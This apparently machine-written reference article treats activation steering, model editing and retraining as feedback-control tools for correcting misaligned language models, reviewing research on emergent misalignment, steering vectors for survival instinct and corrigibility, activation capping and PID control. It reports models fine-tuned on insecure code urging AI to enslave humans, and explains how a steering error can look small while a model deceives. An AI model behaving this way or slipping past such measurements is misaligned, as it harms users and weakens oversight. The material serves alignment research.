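# Activation steering, model editing, concept removal and retraining as ways to correct a misaligned neural network

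## Interventions inside a model as the actuators of a feedback loop

Activation steering, model editing, concept removal and further training change how an already trained neural network, usually a large language model, behaves. Developers usually intervene because a model has become misaligned, meaning that it does things they did not want, such as deceiving users or recommending something dangerous. In February 2025 the researcher Beren Millidge proposed treating each technique as an actuator, something an operator can adjust to change the state of a system. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system in a desired state. This view raises the question of whether the available actuators are reliable enough, and different enough from one another, to correct a misaligned model.

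### The loop and its parts

A room thermostat illustrates the parts of a feedback loop. A thermometer (the sensor) measures the temperature, and the owner chooses a target of 20 degrees (the set-point). A controller subtracts the reading from the set-point and, if the room is too cold, switches on the boiler (the actuator). The room warms, the reading changes, and the cycle starts again. A boiler on a timer has no feedback loop. It runs for an hour each morning whatever the weather, so the room stays cold on a very cold day. A thermostat would keep the boiler running that day until the room reached 20 degrees, and would do the same if a window were left open, without anyone having to predict either.

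Millidge thinks that alignment work has mostly consisted of instilling good behaviour once and hoping that it lasts. He doubts that this can work for models that keep learning after release, and doubts it even more for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build or retrain their own successors. Small deviations would add up over many rounds, and no starting point could be precise enough to prevent this. He compares the approach to aiming a spacecraft at Mars on launch day and never correcting its course. Turbulence on the way up would shift its final angle slightly, enough to make it miss by millions of kilometres, so real missions use thrusters to correct the course along the way. Similarly, developers would pause a model after each round of change, test it for misalignment and correct it before continuing. A decent starting point still matters, because simple controllers work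 best close to the set-point, where a system responds roughly in proportion to small pushes. Millidge believes that some existing models are already close enough.

For the correcting step he lists backpropagation (further training), steering vectors, model editing and concept removal, and he sets two requirements for them. One is the modest requirement that turning a dial labelled "left" further must always move the system further left. The same turn can have a large effect at one setting and almost none at another, but it must never move the system back to the right.

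A line of algebra shows why so little is enough. Let e be the error, the set-point minus the sensor's reading, and let the controller push with strength k·e, so that a larger error gets a larger push. If one unit of push moves the state by g, the error after the next round is

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − gk)·eₜ

The error shrinks for any value of gk between 0 and 2. At gk = 0.5, for example, it halves each round. An operator who knows g only roughly can choose a small k and still correct the error, though slowly. But if g is negative, every correction increases the error, by half each round when gk = −0.5.

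Millidge's other requirement, which is much harder to meet, is that the actuators must span a system's independent dimensions of variation to control it fully. A boiler can change a room's temperature but cannot independently set its humidity, however good the controller is, so controlling both requires a second device. Control theorists call a system controllable when the available actuators can bring it from any state to any other, and they have a formal test for this, which a later section applies to language models. In his practical advice, Millidge asks only for actuators that cover "the majority" of the dimensions along which a model is likely to drift. Coverage is the share of these dimensions that a set of interventions can move.

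These demands lead to three questions about any method: whether it pushes behaviour in the right direction and continues to do so as its strength increases, which behaviours it cannot reach, and how far it can push before it does damage. The thermostat example obscures the third question because a boiler rarely harms the room. In a model, a push strong enough to remove a bad behaviour may also impair arithmetic or cause refusals of harmless requests, and such off-target effects limit the strength that can be used.

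Some actuators for an AI system sit outside the network. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a safety-engineering analysis, lists changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), safeguards on the interface through which customers reach the model, and emergency shutdown. These leave the network unchanged, whereas Millidge's candidates change its internal computation, so understanding them requires some knowledge of what that computation consists of.

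### What there is to adjust inside a network

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. They determine how the network transforms any input, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next unless somebody changes them.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it turns a particular input into an output. They are temporary, because the network computes a new set for each new token. At a given point in the network, the activations form a vector, a list of numbers that can be read as a position in a space with many dimensions. A "direction" in that space is a particular way of changing the whole list at once.

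Layers are the successive stages of a model's computation. Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as alternating between two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer) then works on each position separately. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

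The residual stream connects the model's layers. It is a running vector at each token position that starts as a representation of the token. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues stress that no processing happens in the stream, which serves as a channel between layers. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and whatever a layer has added stays there unless a later layer removes it. This matters for control because anything an experimenter adds to the stream at one layer is available to all the layers after it, in the same form as the network's own intermediate results.

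Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Backpropagation computes all of these rates in one pass backwards through the layers, and the training procedure then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this training on a model that has already had its main training, usually with a small specialised dataset.

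The methods differ in which of these things they change. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) divides those that need no training into activation editing, which includes activation steering, and parameter editing ("parameters" being another word for weights). In the notation of *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026), the experimenter steers by adding a multiple of a vector d to the stream's vector h at layer ℓ, and the remaining layers compute from h + αd with their weights unchanged. When the experimenter stops adding the vector, the model behaves as it did before. According to *MetaSteer* (2026), the residual stream is the most common place to steer because it is accessible throughout the model and information spreads through it. That spread also makes the method imprecise, since one change can affect many later computations.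 A more selective variant strengthens or weakens a single component identified by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many components, which are often interpretable.

Model editing changes the weights, mostly those of the feed-forward layers. Researchers often treat such a layer as a key-value memory, in which one part responds to a pattern in the stream (the key) and another part writes a corresponding vector back (the value). The two best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, solve for a new value vector at feed-forward layers in the middle of the network (*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, 2026).

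Concept removal doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its simplest form takes a unit vector d that represents a concept and subtracts from the activations h their component along d, leaving h − (h·d)d. One can do this while the model runs or, because layers write to the residual stream through a linear operation, build the subtraction permanently into the weights.

Further training has the widest reach because it can in principle change every weight in the network. But experimenters often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

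### Emergent misalignment, a reproducible fault

Testing an actuator requires a system that has gone wrong in a known way. Researchers have had a convenient one since 2025. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. Nothing in the data marked the code as unsafe. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The model also gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, when asked for its philosophical thoughts, it proposed that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of these unrelated questions, against 0% for the original model.

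The fault was not a general loss of restraint. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model refused to give a recipe for napalm but suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who complained about her husband. Betley's group also compared it with jailbroken models, which were fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The model trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to innocuous questions much more often than the jailbroken models did. A model that the group trained on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code was not enough to cause the problem.

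The group named the effect emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly. Fine-tuning must have caused an increase in misaligned behaviour, both the prompts and the content of the bad answers must lie outside the domain of the training data, and the change must not be merely a loss of ability. This definition excludes a model that gives bad medical advice after being fine-tuned on such advice, as well as one that has only started to ramble.

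Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently, across two random seeds, in only 2 of the 12 open models trained on insecure code, both above 200 billion parameters. Other training data are more effective. Quanta Magazine reports that models trained on bad medical or financial advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. The effect is useful for testing corrections even if it is not universal, because it is easy to produce in some models and absent before the fine-tuning, so there is a known healthy state to return to.

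### The objection that the sensor is the hard part

A commenter on Millidge's essay objected that control theory is useful when engineers have only weak or indirect control over a system, whereas developers can change any weight in a neural network. In the commenter's view, developers lack a clear set-point and a reliable way to measure how far a model is from it. If they had such a measurement, they could follow its gradient straight to the goal without control theory. Without it, feedback would not help, because a controller can be no better than its measurements.

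The first half of this objection is weaker than it seems. Following a gradient is backpropagation, which is on Millidge's own list, so the objector is claiming that one actuator would make the others unnecessary. That would be true if the measurement were accurate and complete and yielded a gradient, but tests for misalignment usually don't meet all three conditions. In a typical test, a second model grades the model's answer, which gives a score but doesn't directly show how to change each weight. The developers have to train on a substitute, such as a set of good answers, and hope that the score improves. Millidge also had in mind a model that continues to learn, which might need correcting again even after one correction succeeds.

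Poor measurement is also a reason to prefer weaker actuators. Training that can alter billions of weights has many ways to improve a score without improving the behaviour behind it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that pressure on a proxy tends to break its link with what it stood for. A push along one chosen direction has far fewer ways to improve the score misleadingly, but because it is so narrow, it may miss the fault altogether.

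The second half of the objection seems to be right. Elija Perrier's toy model of alignment as a control problem makes it easy to see where the trouble lies. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, takes the weights w as the state and the training update u as the control, with ξ for the randomness of training:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ

The sensor is one safety score, a weighted sum of the weights plus measurement noise v:

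yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

In this model the actuator is perfect, since u can move every weight. But the sensor measures movement only along the direction c, so the network could drift any distance at right angles to c without changing the score. Steady bias in the sensor is a bigger problem than noise, because averaging repeated readings removes only the noise. If a thermostat's thermometer hangs above the radiator and reads three degrees high, the room will stay three degrees too cold, however good the boiler is.

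Research on emergent misalignment shows both weaknesses. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley's group selected because the answers were striking. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the group had fixed in advance. Domingues and colleagues scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong, a difference that a single score would hide. An apparent repair can also be misleading. In the experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. But much of the effect came from a difference in the length of the training responses, and the quick cure disappeared when the experimenters evened out the lengths.

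Other commenters questioned the essay's treatment of dynamics. One noted that nobody knows the "physics" of self-improvement the way engineers know the physics of flight. Another pointed out that control theory tends to assume smooth change, whereas retraining proceeds in finite steps, and a small step could have a large effect. Pausing after every round, as Millidge suggests, limits the harm from a jump only if the tests detect it. Millidge does not deny any of this, and he lists the choice of sensors first among his open questions. That choice also affects how to interpret experiments on actuators. If an intervention is reported to have halved misalignment, that result is relative to the particular questions and judge used to measure it.

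## Activation steering, from a fixed vector to feedback

Activation steering is easy to build and to switch off, so it is a natural first method to try for correcting a model. It requires a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to some behaviour, a layer at which to add the direction, and a strength. The usual form adds the same vector in every conversation, however the model is behaving. Some newer methods read the activations while the model runs and adjust the vector in response.

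### Building a vector from paired examples

The standard method is contrastive activation addition. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested it on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They studied seven behaviours, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), refusal, a survival instinct, and corrigibility, which here means accepting changes that the developers want to make. For each behaviour they assembled multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like.

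Each question yields a pair of prompts that are identical except for the last letter, which is the answer. One prompt ends with the letter for "yes, I consent" and the other with the letter for "no". The experimenters ran the model on both prompts, recorded the residual stream at one layer at the position of that letter, and subtracted the second recording from the first. The steering vector v is the average of these differences over the dataset D:

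v = (1/|D|) · Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

Here a(p, c) is the activation vector when question p ends with answer c, and c₊ is the answer that shows the behaviour.

Subtracting within each pair removes whatever the two prompts share, such as topic and wording, but not the difference between the letters A and B, which also affects the activations. Averaging over pairs cancels that difference only if each letter is the positive answer about equally often. Suppose activations had two coordinates, one for the behaviour and one for the letter. A pair whose positive answer is A might give (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and a pair whose positive answer is B might give (5, 4) − (3, 3) = (2, 1). Their average is (2, 0), which keeps the behaviour difference and removes the letter difference.

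Panickssery and colleagues steered the model by applying h ← h + αv at the chosen layer and at every token position after the user's prompt, including each token the model writes. In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. With the sycophancy vector and α = 2, the 7-billion-parameter model called the plan a great idea, while with α = −2 it warned about sugar and calories.

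The effect also shows up in averages over 50 questions not used to build the vector. Without steering, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the survival-instinct answer an average probability of 0.35. Adding the vector once (α = 1) raised this to 0.63, and subtracting it once lowered it to 0.28. For corrigibility, the figures were 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with addition and 0.45 with subtraction. Steering also added to the effect of instructions. A system prompt asking for corrigible behaviour brought the probability to 0.79 alone and to 0.93 with the vector.

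Sycophancy was an exception in this test. Subtracting its vector lowered the probability from 0.63 to 0.56, as intended, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. If this reversal is more than noise, it violates Millidge's modest requirement that a dial should always move the system the same way. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) covers a much broader set of behaviours and reports that steering is unreliable for many of them.

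### Choosing the layer, the sign and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found that the effect peaked at layer 13 and its neighbours in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Earlier layers may do worse partly because the network has not yet computed anything as abstract as the behaviour. In plots of the recorded activations, the two kinds of answer began to separate only about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal they separated abruptly between layers 9 and 10. A vector taken from layer 13 still worked at other layers, sometimes better at earlier ones, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the network has already used the relevant information by then.

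Because of the order of subtraction, a positive α increases the behaviour and a negative α reduces it. In the survival-instinct test, addition raised the probability of the behaviour by 0.28, while subtraction lowered it by only 0.07. The vectors for short-sighted reward-seeking and for coordinating with other AI systems showed the same asymmetry. This matters for correcting a model, which requires subtraction, the weaker direction. But these chat models had already been through safety training, which left less of the bad behaviour to remove, so the asymmetry might be smaller in a badly misaligned model.

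Strength is the easiest setting to misread in this literature, because the size of the push depends on both α and the length of v, which varies with the examples that produced it. Panickssery and colleagues therefore rescaled their vectors to the same length for all seven behaviours. They did not rescale across layers, although the norm (the length) of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth. A push of length 10 is a fifth of the stream's norm when that norm is 50, but only a fiftieth when it is 500. They acknowledge that a constant multiplier may have favoured some layers in their search, since the best strength could differ from layer to layer.

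A better convention is to state the push as a fraction of the stream's usual norm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, first measured the average norm n at the layer in question on a large set of real chat conversations and scaled their vectors to it. With v̂ for the vector shortened to length 1, this amounts to

h ← h + s·n·v̂

so that s = 0.2 means a push one fifth as long as a typical activation, whatever the layer or the model. The convention doesn't reveal how large s can safely be. Panickssery and colleagues found that larger multipliers made the text worse, both to human readers and to the model that graded it, and they restricted the range for that reason. They suspect that part of the problem is pushing at every position, and that a few well-chosen tokens might tolerate more.

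### Other sources of directions

Averaging over hundreds of pairs improved on a simpler method. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues built each vector from a single pair of prompts, mostly in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" gave a vector that turned a hostile continuation of "I hate you because" into a declaration of love. Using the activations for one prompt alone worked less well, because the second prompt helps specify which aspect of the first matters.

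Their most thorough test used a vector for weddings, made by subtracting the activations for blank spaces from those for the word "weddings". They added it at each of the model's 48 layers in turn and counted how many of 200 continuations of an unrelated sentence contained a word about weddings. At the best layer, the sixth, more than 90% did, compared with about 2% without steering. This layer is much earlier in the network than the best one for changing corrigibility in Llama 2, so the choice of layer does not carry over from one use to another. The strength does not carry over either. Turner and colleagues typically multiplied their vectors by 3 to 15, but these multipliers cannot be compared with the 1 and 2 used for Llama 2, because the vectors have different lengths.

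Steering can also start from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. According to Panickssery and colleagues, Kenneth Li's group used probes in Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method, to find a small number of attention heads (separate parts of an attention layer) whose outputs differ between true and false statements. The method then shifts those outputs in the direction from the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

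An experimenter can also train the vector, by freezing the model's weights and using gradient descent to find values for the vector that produce the wanted output. Turner and colleagues describe early work of this kind by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who found vectors that made a frozen model reproduce particular sentences almost perfectly. A single vector can therefore control the output closely, but each new vector needs its own training run. Training also brings back some of the danger of optimising against a score, which a simple difference of averages avoids.

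All of these methods start with a behaviour that someone has already specified. Sparse autoencoders instead produce many directions, called latents, without labelled examples, and researchers then look for the ones that correspond to something they care about. That could help with a fault nobody anticipated, provided that someone recognises the corresponding latent.

### Pushing only when the reading calls for it

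A steering vector can also be used to measure a behaviour. The dot product ⟨h, v⟩ of an activation h with a direction v of length 1 is called the projection, and it measures how far the activation extends in that direction. When Panickssery and colleagues compared the activations at each token of a reply with their refusal vector, the projection was positive for "I cannot help" and negative for a phrase about hacking into a friend's account. A small feedback loop inside the model can therefore use the same vector to measure a behaviour and change it.

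Conditional steering uses this in the plainest way. The operator sets a threshold θ and adds the vector only when a reading exceeds it:

h ← h + αv if ⟨h, c⟩ > θ, and otherwise h stays as it is

The direction c used to read the activation can differ from the direction v used to push it. For instance, c could indicate a dangerous request and v could produce a refusal, so that ordinary requests are not steered. But the push is applied either at full strength or not at all, so an activation just over the threshold gets the same correction as one far beyond it, while one just below gets none.

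Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues introduced and which they regard as a form of conditional steering, makes the push proportional to the shortfall. With a direction v of length 1 and a threshold τ, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If τ = 2, an activation with a projection of 1.2 is 0.8 too low. The minimum is then −0.8, so the rule adds 0.8·v and raises the projection to exactly 2. If the projection is 2.5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The "cap" in this version is actually a lower limit. The vector v must have length 1, because the rule would overshoot with a longer vector and fall short with a shorter one. In the earlier error equation, capping has gk = 1 whenever the projection is too low, so it removes the error at that layer in one step.

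Later layers keep adding to the residual stream and can lower the projection again. Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap activations at several layers at once to get a useful effect.

The direction that Lu and colleagues held in place, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a model is behaving like its usual self. Developers train chat models to play a helpful assistant, but the models can play many other characters. The researchers wrote prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five versions for each role, and had each model answer the same 240 questions in every role. They averaged the activations over each role's answers and kept only the roles that a grading model judged to be fully played. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles, computed separately at every layer. It lies close to the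 main direction in which the characters vary.

Some conversations moved the models along this axis even though no one was trying to manipulate them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with code or writing. They moved away from it when the user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. The latest user message predicted a large part of the model's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Unlike Millidge's spacecraft, whose early deviation grows with distance, the models shifted in response to individual messages, and requests for practical explanations tended to bring them back toward the assistant end. A correction that acts at every token suits this kind of drift well.

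To set the threshold, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 responses, some in the default persona and some in other roles, and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as floors. The 25th percentile gave the best compromise between safety and ability. They note that it is close to the average projection of the assistant's own responses. If so, capping will often raise activations slightly even in ordinary conversations, which makes it more notable that the models kept their abilities.

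They tested capping on Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with an instruction to play a character likely to comply. The best setting capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen (46 to 53) and 16 of the 80 in Llama (56 to 71). Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, while scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. Without steering, 65% to 89% of such prompts drew harmful responses across the models in the study, so a 60% relative reduction would still leave about 26% to 36%.

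The result probably looks somewhat better than it should, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the threshold using the same evaluations they report. They also tried the chosen settings on a few long conversations. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new form of machine consciousness, even after the user mentioned a worried family. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the experimenters replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered more cautiously and Llama suggested contact with other people. These cases are encouraging but few, and a real user might have replied differently to the changed answers.

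### Ordinary steering as a proportional controller

Capping uses feedback without the theory that engineers have built around it. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) connects steering to that theory by treating the network's layers as successive moments in time. The state is the activation at layer ℓ, and the error r(ℓ) is the average activation on wanted examples, such as non-toxic text, minus the average on unwanted ones. Adding a multiple of r(ℓ) to the activation is then a proportional controller, because the correction is proportional to the error.

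Proportional control has a well-known weakness. Imagine a radiator whose output is proportional to how far the room is below 20 degrees. On a cold day the room loses heat constantly, so the radiator must keep running, but at exactly 20 degrees its output would be zero. The room therefore settles somewhat below the target. Adding a constant disturbance w to the error equation from the start of this reference gives

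eₜ₊₁ = (1 − gk)·eₜ + w

and the error settles at w/(gk) instead of zero. With gk = 0.5 and w = 1 it stays at 2. Pushing harder shrinks it, but at some point the corrections begin to overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues prove that steering with a proportional term has the same residual error whenever a disturbance persists through the layers. In a network, the disturbance stands for the ways in which individual prompts depart from the average.

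The standard remedy in engineering is a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. PID steering computes the push u at layer ℓ as

u(ℓ) = Kₚ·r(ℓ) + Kᵢ·[r(0) + … + r(ℓ−1)] + K_d·[r(ℓ) − r(ℓ−1)]

where Kₚ, Kᵢ and K_d set the weight of each term. The integral term adds up past errors. It keeps growing as long as any error remains, and once the error has gone it continues to supply the constant push that cancels the disturbance. In the numerical example, an integral gain of 0.1 brings the error from 2 to zero in about ten steps and then slightly past it, since the accumulated sum takes time to run down. The derivative term counters this overshoot. When the error is falling quickly, r(ℓ) − r(ℓ−1) is negative and reduces the push.

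The guarantees need assumptions about how much a layer can enlarge an error. This depends on the layer's Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output number changes with each input number. Let M be the most that the average Jacobian of any layer can stretch an error, q the most that it can stretch an error after the proportional correction, and h the size of the integral gain. If q + M·h is below 1, the error stays bounded for bounded disturbances, and the integral term cancels only the part of the disturbance that lies in directions the layers can produce. For example, if M is 1.2 and Kₚ is 0.5, then q is 0.6 and the integral gain must stay below a third. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that a small enough derivative term preserves this stability and does not increase the first overshoot.

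Knowing where the error finally settles is less useful in a network than in a factory, because a model with a few dozen layers may end before the error settles. Nguyen and colleagues checked the pattern in an untrained 150-layer network and in a trained Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. The proportional controller left a residual error in both. Adding the integral term removed this error but caused a large overshoot, which the derivative term reduced.

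They then measured toxicity on 1,000 text openings that language models often continue offensively. A classifier labelled 4.17% of the continuations by Google's Gemma 2 2B as toxic without steering and 0.51% with PID steering. For Llama 3 8B the rate fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. Both are roughly eightfold reductions, but they were smaller when a language model rated toxicity instead, from 13.42% to 2.90% for Gemma and from 15.00% to 4.36% for Llama. Proportional steering that takes account of its own effects on earlier layers gave most of the same benefit, with classifier rates of 0.68% and 1.21%. The margins of error overlap with those for PID steering, so the extra terms may well help, but on this evidence only a little.

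PID steering is also less of a feedback loop than its name suggests. The experimenter computes the steering vectors from errors averaged over a fixed set of training examples, and the vectors then stay the same in every conversation. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) makes this criticism and calls the result effectively open-loop.

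### Planning the push with a linear model of the layers

Skifstad and colleagues remeasure the error each time the model produces a token. At each layer ℓ, they take the activation z at the last token position and compute its projection onto a direction v(ℓ) of length 1, which comes from the usual difference of averages. The set-point β*(ℓ) is the target for that projection. Activations grow with depth, so they scale the target to each layer by setting β*(ℓ) = λ·μ(ℓ), where μ(ℓ) is the distance between the two averages at that layer and λ is an adjustable number shared by all layers. The error is β*(ℓ) − ⟨z, v(ℓ)⟩.

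The smallest push that removes this error at one layer is the error times v(ℓ). This works like capping, except that it also brings the projection down when it is above the target, where capping would leave it alone. But choosing the best push for each layer separately may take more pushing across the whole network than necessary. If the next few layers amplify a change threefold, a small early push is enough, and if they shrink it, it is better to push later. Planning therefore requires a model of what each layer does to a small change.

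A transformer layer is not linear, but Skifstad and colleagues argue that its response to small changes is close enough to linear for planning. They computed a layer's Jacobians for different prompts and compared the directions that each Jacobian amplifies most, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In Gemma 2 2B, agreement for unrelated prompts was around 0.8 in the early and late layers and weaker in between. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the intermediate layers. The approximation is therefore least accurate in the middle layers, where ordinary steering often works best.

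With a linear model they can use the linear quadratic regulator, a method from the 1960s that finds the sequence of pushes with the lowest total cost. The cost adds up, over all layers,

δzᵀQδz + uᵀRu

where δz is the deviation from the target state and u is the push. The matrices Q and R set the price of each. If there were only one layer, which neither enlarged nor shrank the error, and both prices were equal, the cheapest solution would be to correct exactly half the error. With many layers the method works backwards from the last one, so that the correction at each layer takes account of everything that follows. The result is a matrix K(ℓ) for each layer and the rule

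u(ℓ) = [β*(ℓ) − ⟨z, v(ℓ)⟩] · K(ℓ)v(ℓ)

The term in brackets is the error measured as the model runs. The product K(ℓ)v(ℓ) does not depend on the conversation, so the experimenter can compute it once in advance. For a single behaviour, the method therefore still pushes along one fixed direction at each layer. Feedback changes only the strength of the push, which it regulates better than a fixed setting does.

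Skifstad and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. The bound adds the initial deviation to the errors that arise at each later layer, with each term reduced or enlarged by the layers in between. New errors arise because the linear model ignores curvature and because the planned path is an average over examples, which the network would not follow exactly. For example, if the steered layers halve any deviation and each adds a new error of at most 0.1, an initial deviation of 4 fades and the bound approaches 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2. If the steered layers enlarge deviations, the bound grows and guarantees little.

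The theorem assumes that each layer's response is smooth and that its curvature has a known bound near the planned path. Nobody has such a bound for a real model, so the experimenters estimated it from sampled runs of Gemma 2 2B. The resulting limit held at every layer in the ten runs they plotted. This is a reasonable check for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't establish a limit for unusual prompts that take the activations far from the path, where a safety guarantee would be most valuable.

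In Skifstad and colleagues' toxicity test, optimal control did better than the alternatives in every model. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations over five sets of 1,000 trials. "PID with live readings" is a variant they built for comparison, with the same set-point as their own method.

| Model | No steering | PID steering | PID with live readings | Optimal control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
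| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72 | not tested | 0.28 | 0.22 |

These figures are reductions of 17 to 43 times, so the smallest falls short of the thirtyfold reduction the paper claims. In the third row, PID steering with precomputed vectors did not reduce toxicity in Qwen 2.5 14B, while the version with live readings cut it to less than a fifth of its original level. Live readings made almost no difference in the two smaller models. The two versions also use different set-points, so feedback may not fully explain the difference even for Qwen. The evidence for planning is stronger in the first three models than in the largest, where optimal control and live PID were within each other's margin of error.

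In Gemma, the gain came with worse perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model. It rose from 8.95 to 12.26, the highest value of any method in the comparison. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed close to those of the unsteered models in all four cases.

Truthfulness was harder to improve without harming other abilities. Skifstad and colleagues measured it with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied the percentage of true answers by the percentage of informative ones, so that a model could not score well by declining to answer. Optimal control raised this score from 53 to 76 in Qwen 2.5 14B and from 55 to 85 in Qwen 2.5 32B. But MMLU scores fell by about seven points in both, from 78.8 to 71.7 and from 82.8 to 75.4. In the 14B model, a competing method, ODESteer, reached 72 on truthfulness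 and lost less than one point on MMLU, a trade-off many developers would prefer. In Llama 3 8B, optimal control raised truthfulness from 46 to 64 with no loss on MMLU, though PID with live readings did nearly as well.

### A small error does not mean good behaviour

Each of these controllers works on a quantity in activation space: the shortfall of a projection for capping, a difference between average activations for PID steering, and the distance of a projection from its target for optimal control. The theorems cover only these quantities, so a controller could hold its error at zero while the model deceives a user, if the deception does not show along the chosen direction. Perrier's toy model has the same limitation, but with weights instead of activations.

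How much this matters depends on how closely the reading follows the behaviour, which Lu and colleagues measured for their axis. They placed models at 2,750 starting points by having them answer one harmless question in character, and then asked each of 440 harmful questions. The position on the axis after the first answer correlated moderately with the rate of harmful replies to the second question, with coefficients between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the rest depends on which character the model is playing. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Activations close to the assistant end, however, very rarely led to harm. Being near that end is therefore a fairly good sign that a model is safe in this particular respect, but distance from it is a poor measure of how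 dangerous the model has become. A floor, unlike a two-sided target, relies only on the axis to indicate safety.

People measure actual behaviour earlier, when they choose the settings for these methods. Lu and colleagues selected their threshold by counting harmful answers, and Skifstad and colleagues tuned λ and the two penalty matrices using toxicity scores and measures of text quality. Skifstad and colleagues also found that the relation between λ and how often a concept appears in the text varies between concepts, so the setting for one behaviour cannot be inferred from the setting for another. A fast feedback loop inside the model holds a projection steady at every token, while people use behavioural tests in a slower loop outside the model to decide where the projection should be.

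The slow loop would have to run again whenever the model changes, since further training could shift both the direction and its normal range. How often this would be needed is an open question, but one experiment suggests that directions can be fairly durable. Panickssery and colleagues took vectors from the original Llama 2, before any chat training, and found that they still steered the chat version, most strongly between layers 10 and 15.

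## How reliably steering changes behaviour

A steering vector can make a behaviour more common on average but rarer on many individual prompts. If a vector raises a model's score for some behaviour by 1 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other 40%, the average score still rises by 0.4. Millidge's modest requirement, that a stronger push must give more of the effect, therefore has to hold for individual prompts as well as for averages. Early work on steering mostly reported averages, and closer tests have given less favourable results.

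### Variation from one prompt to the next

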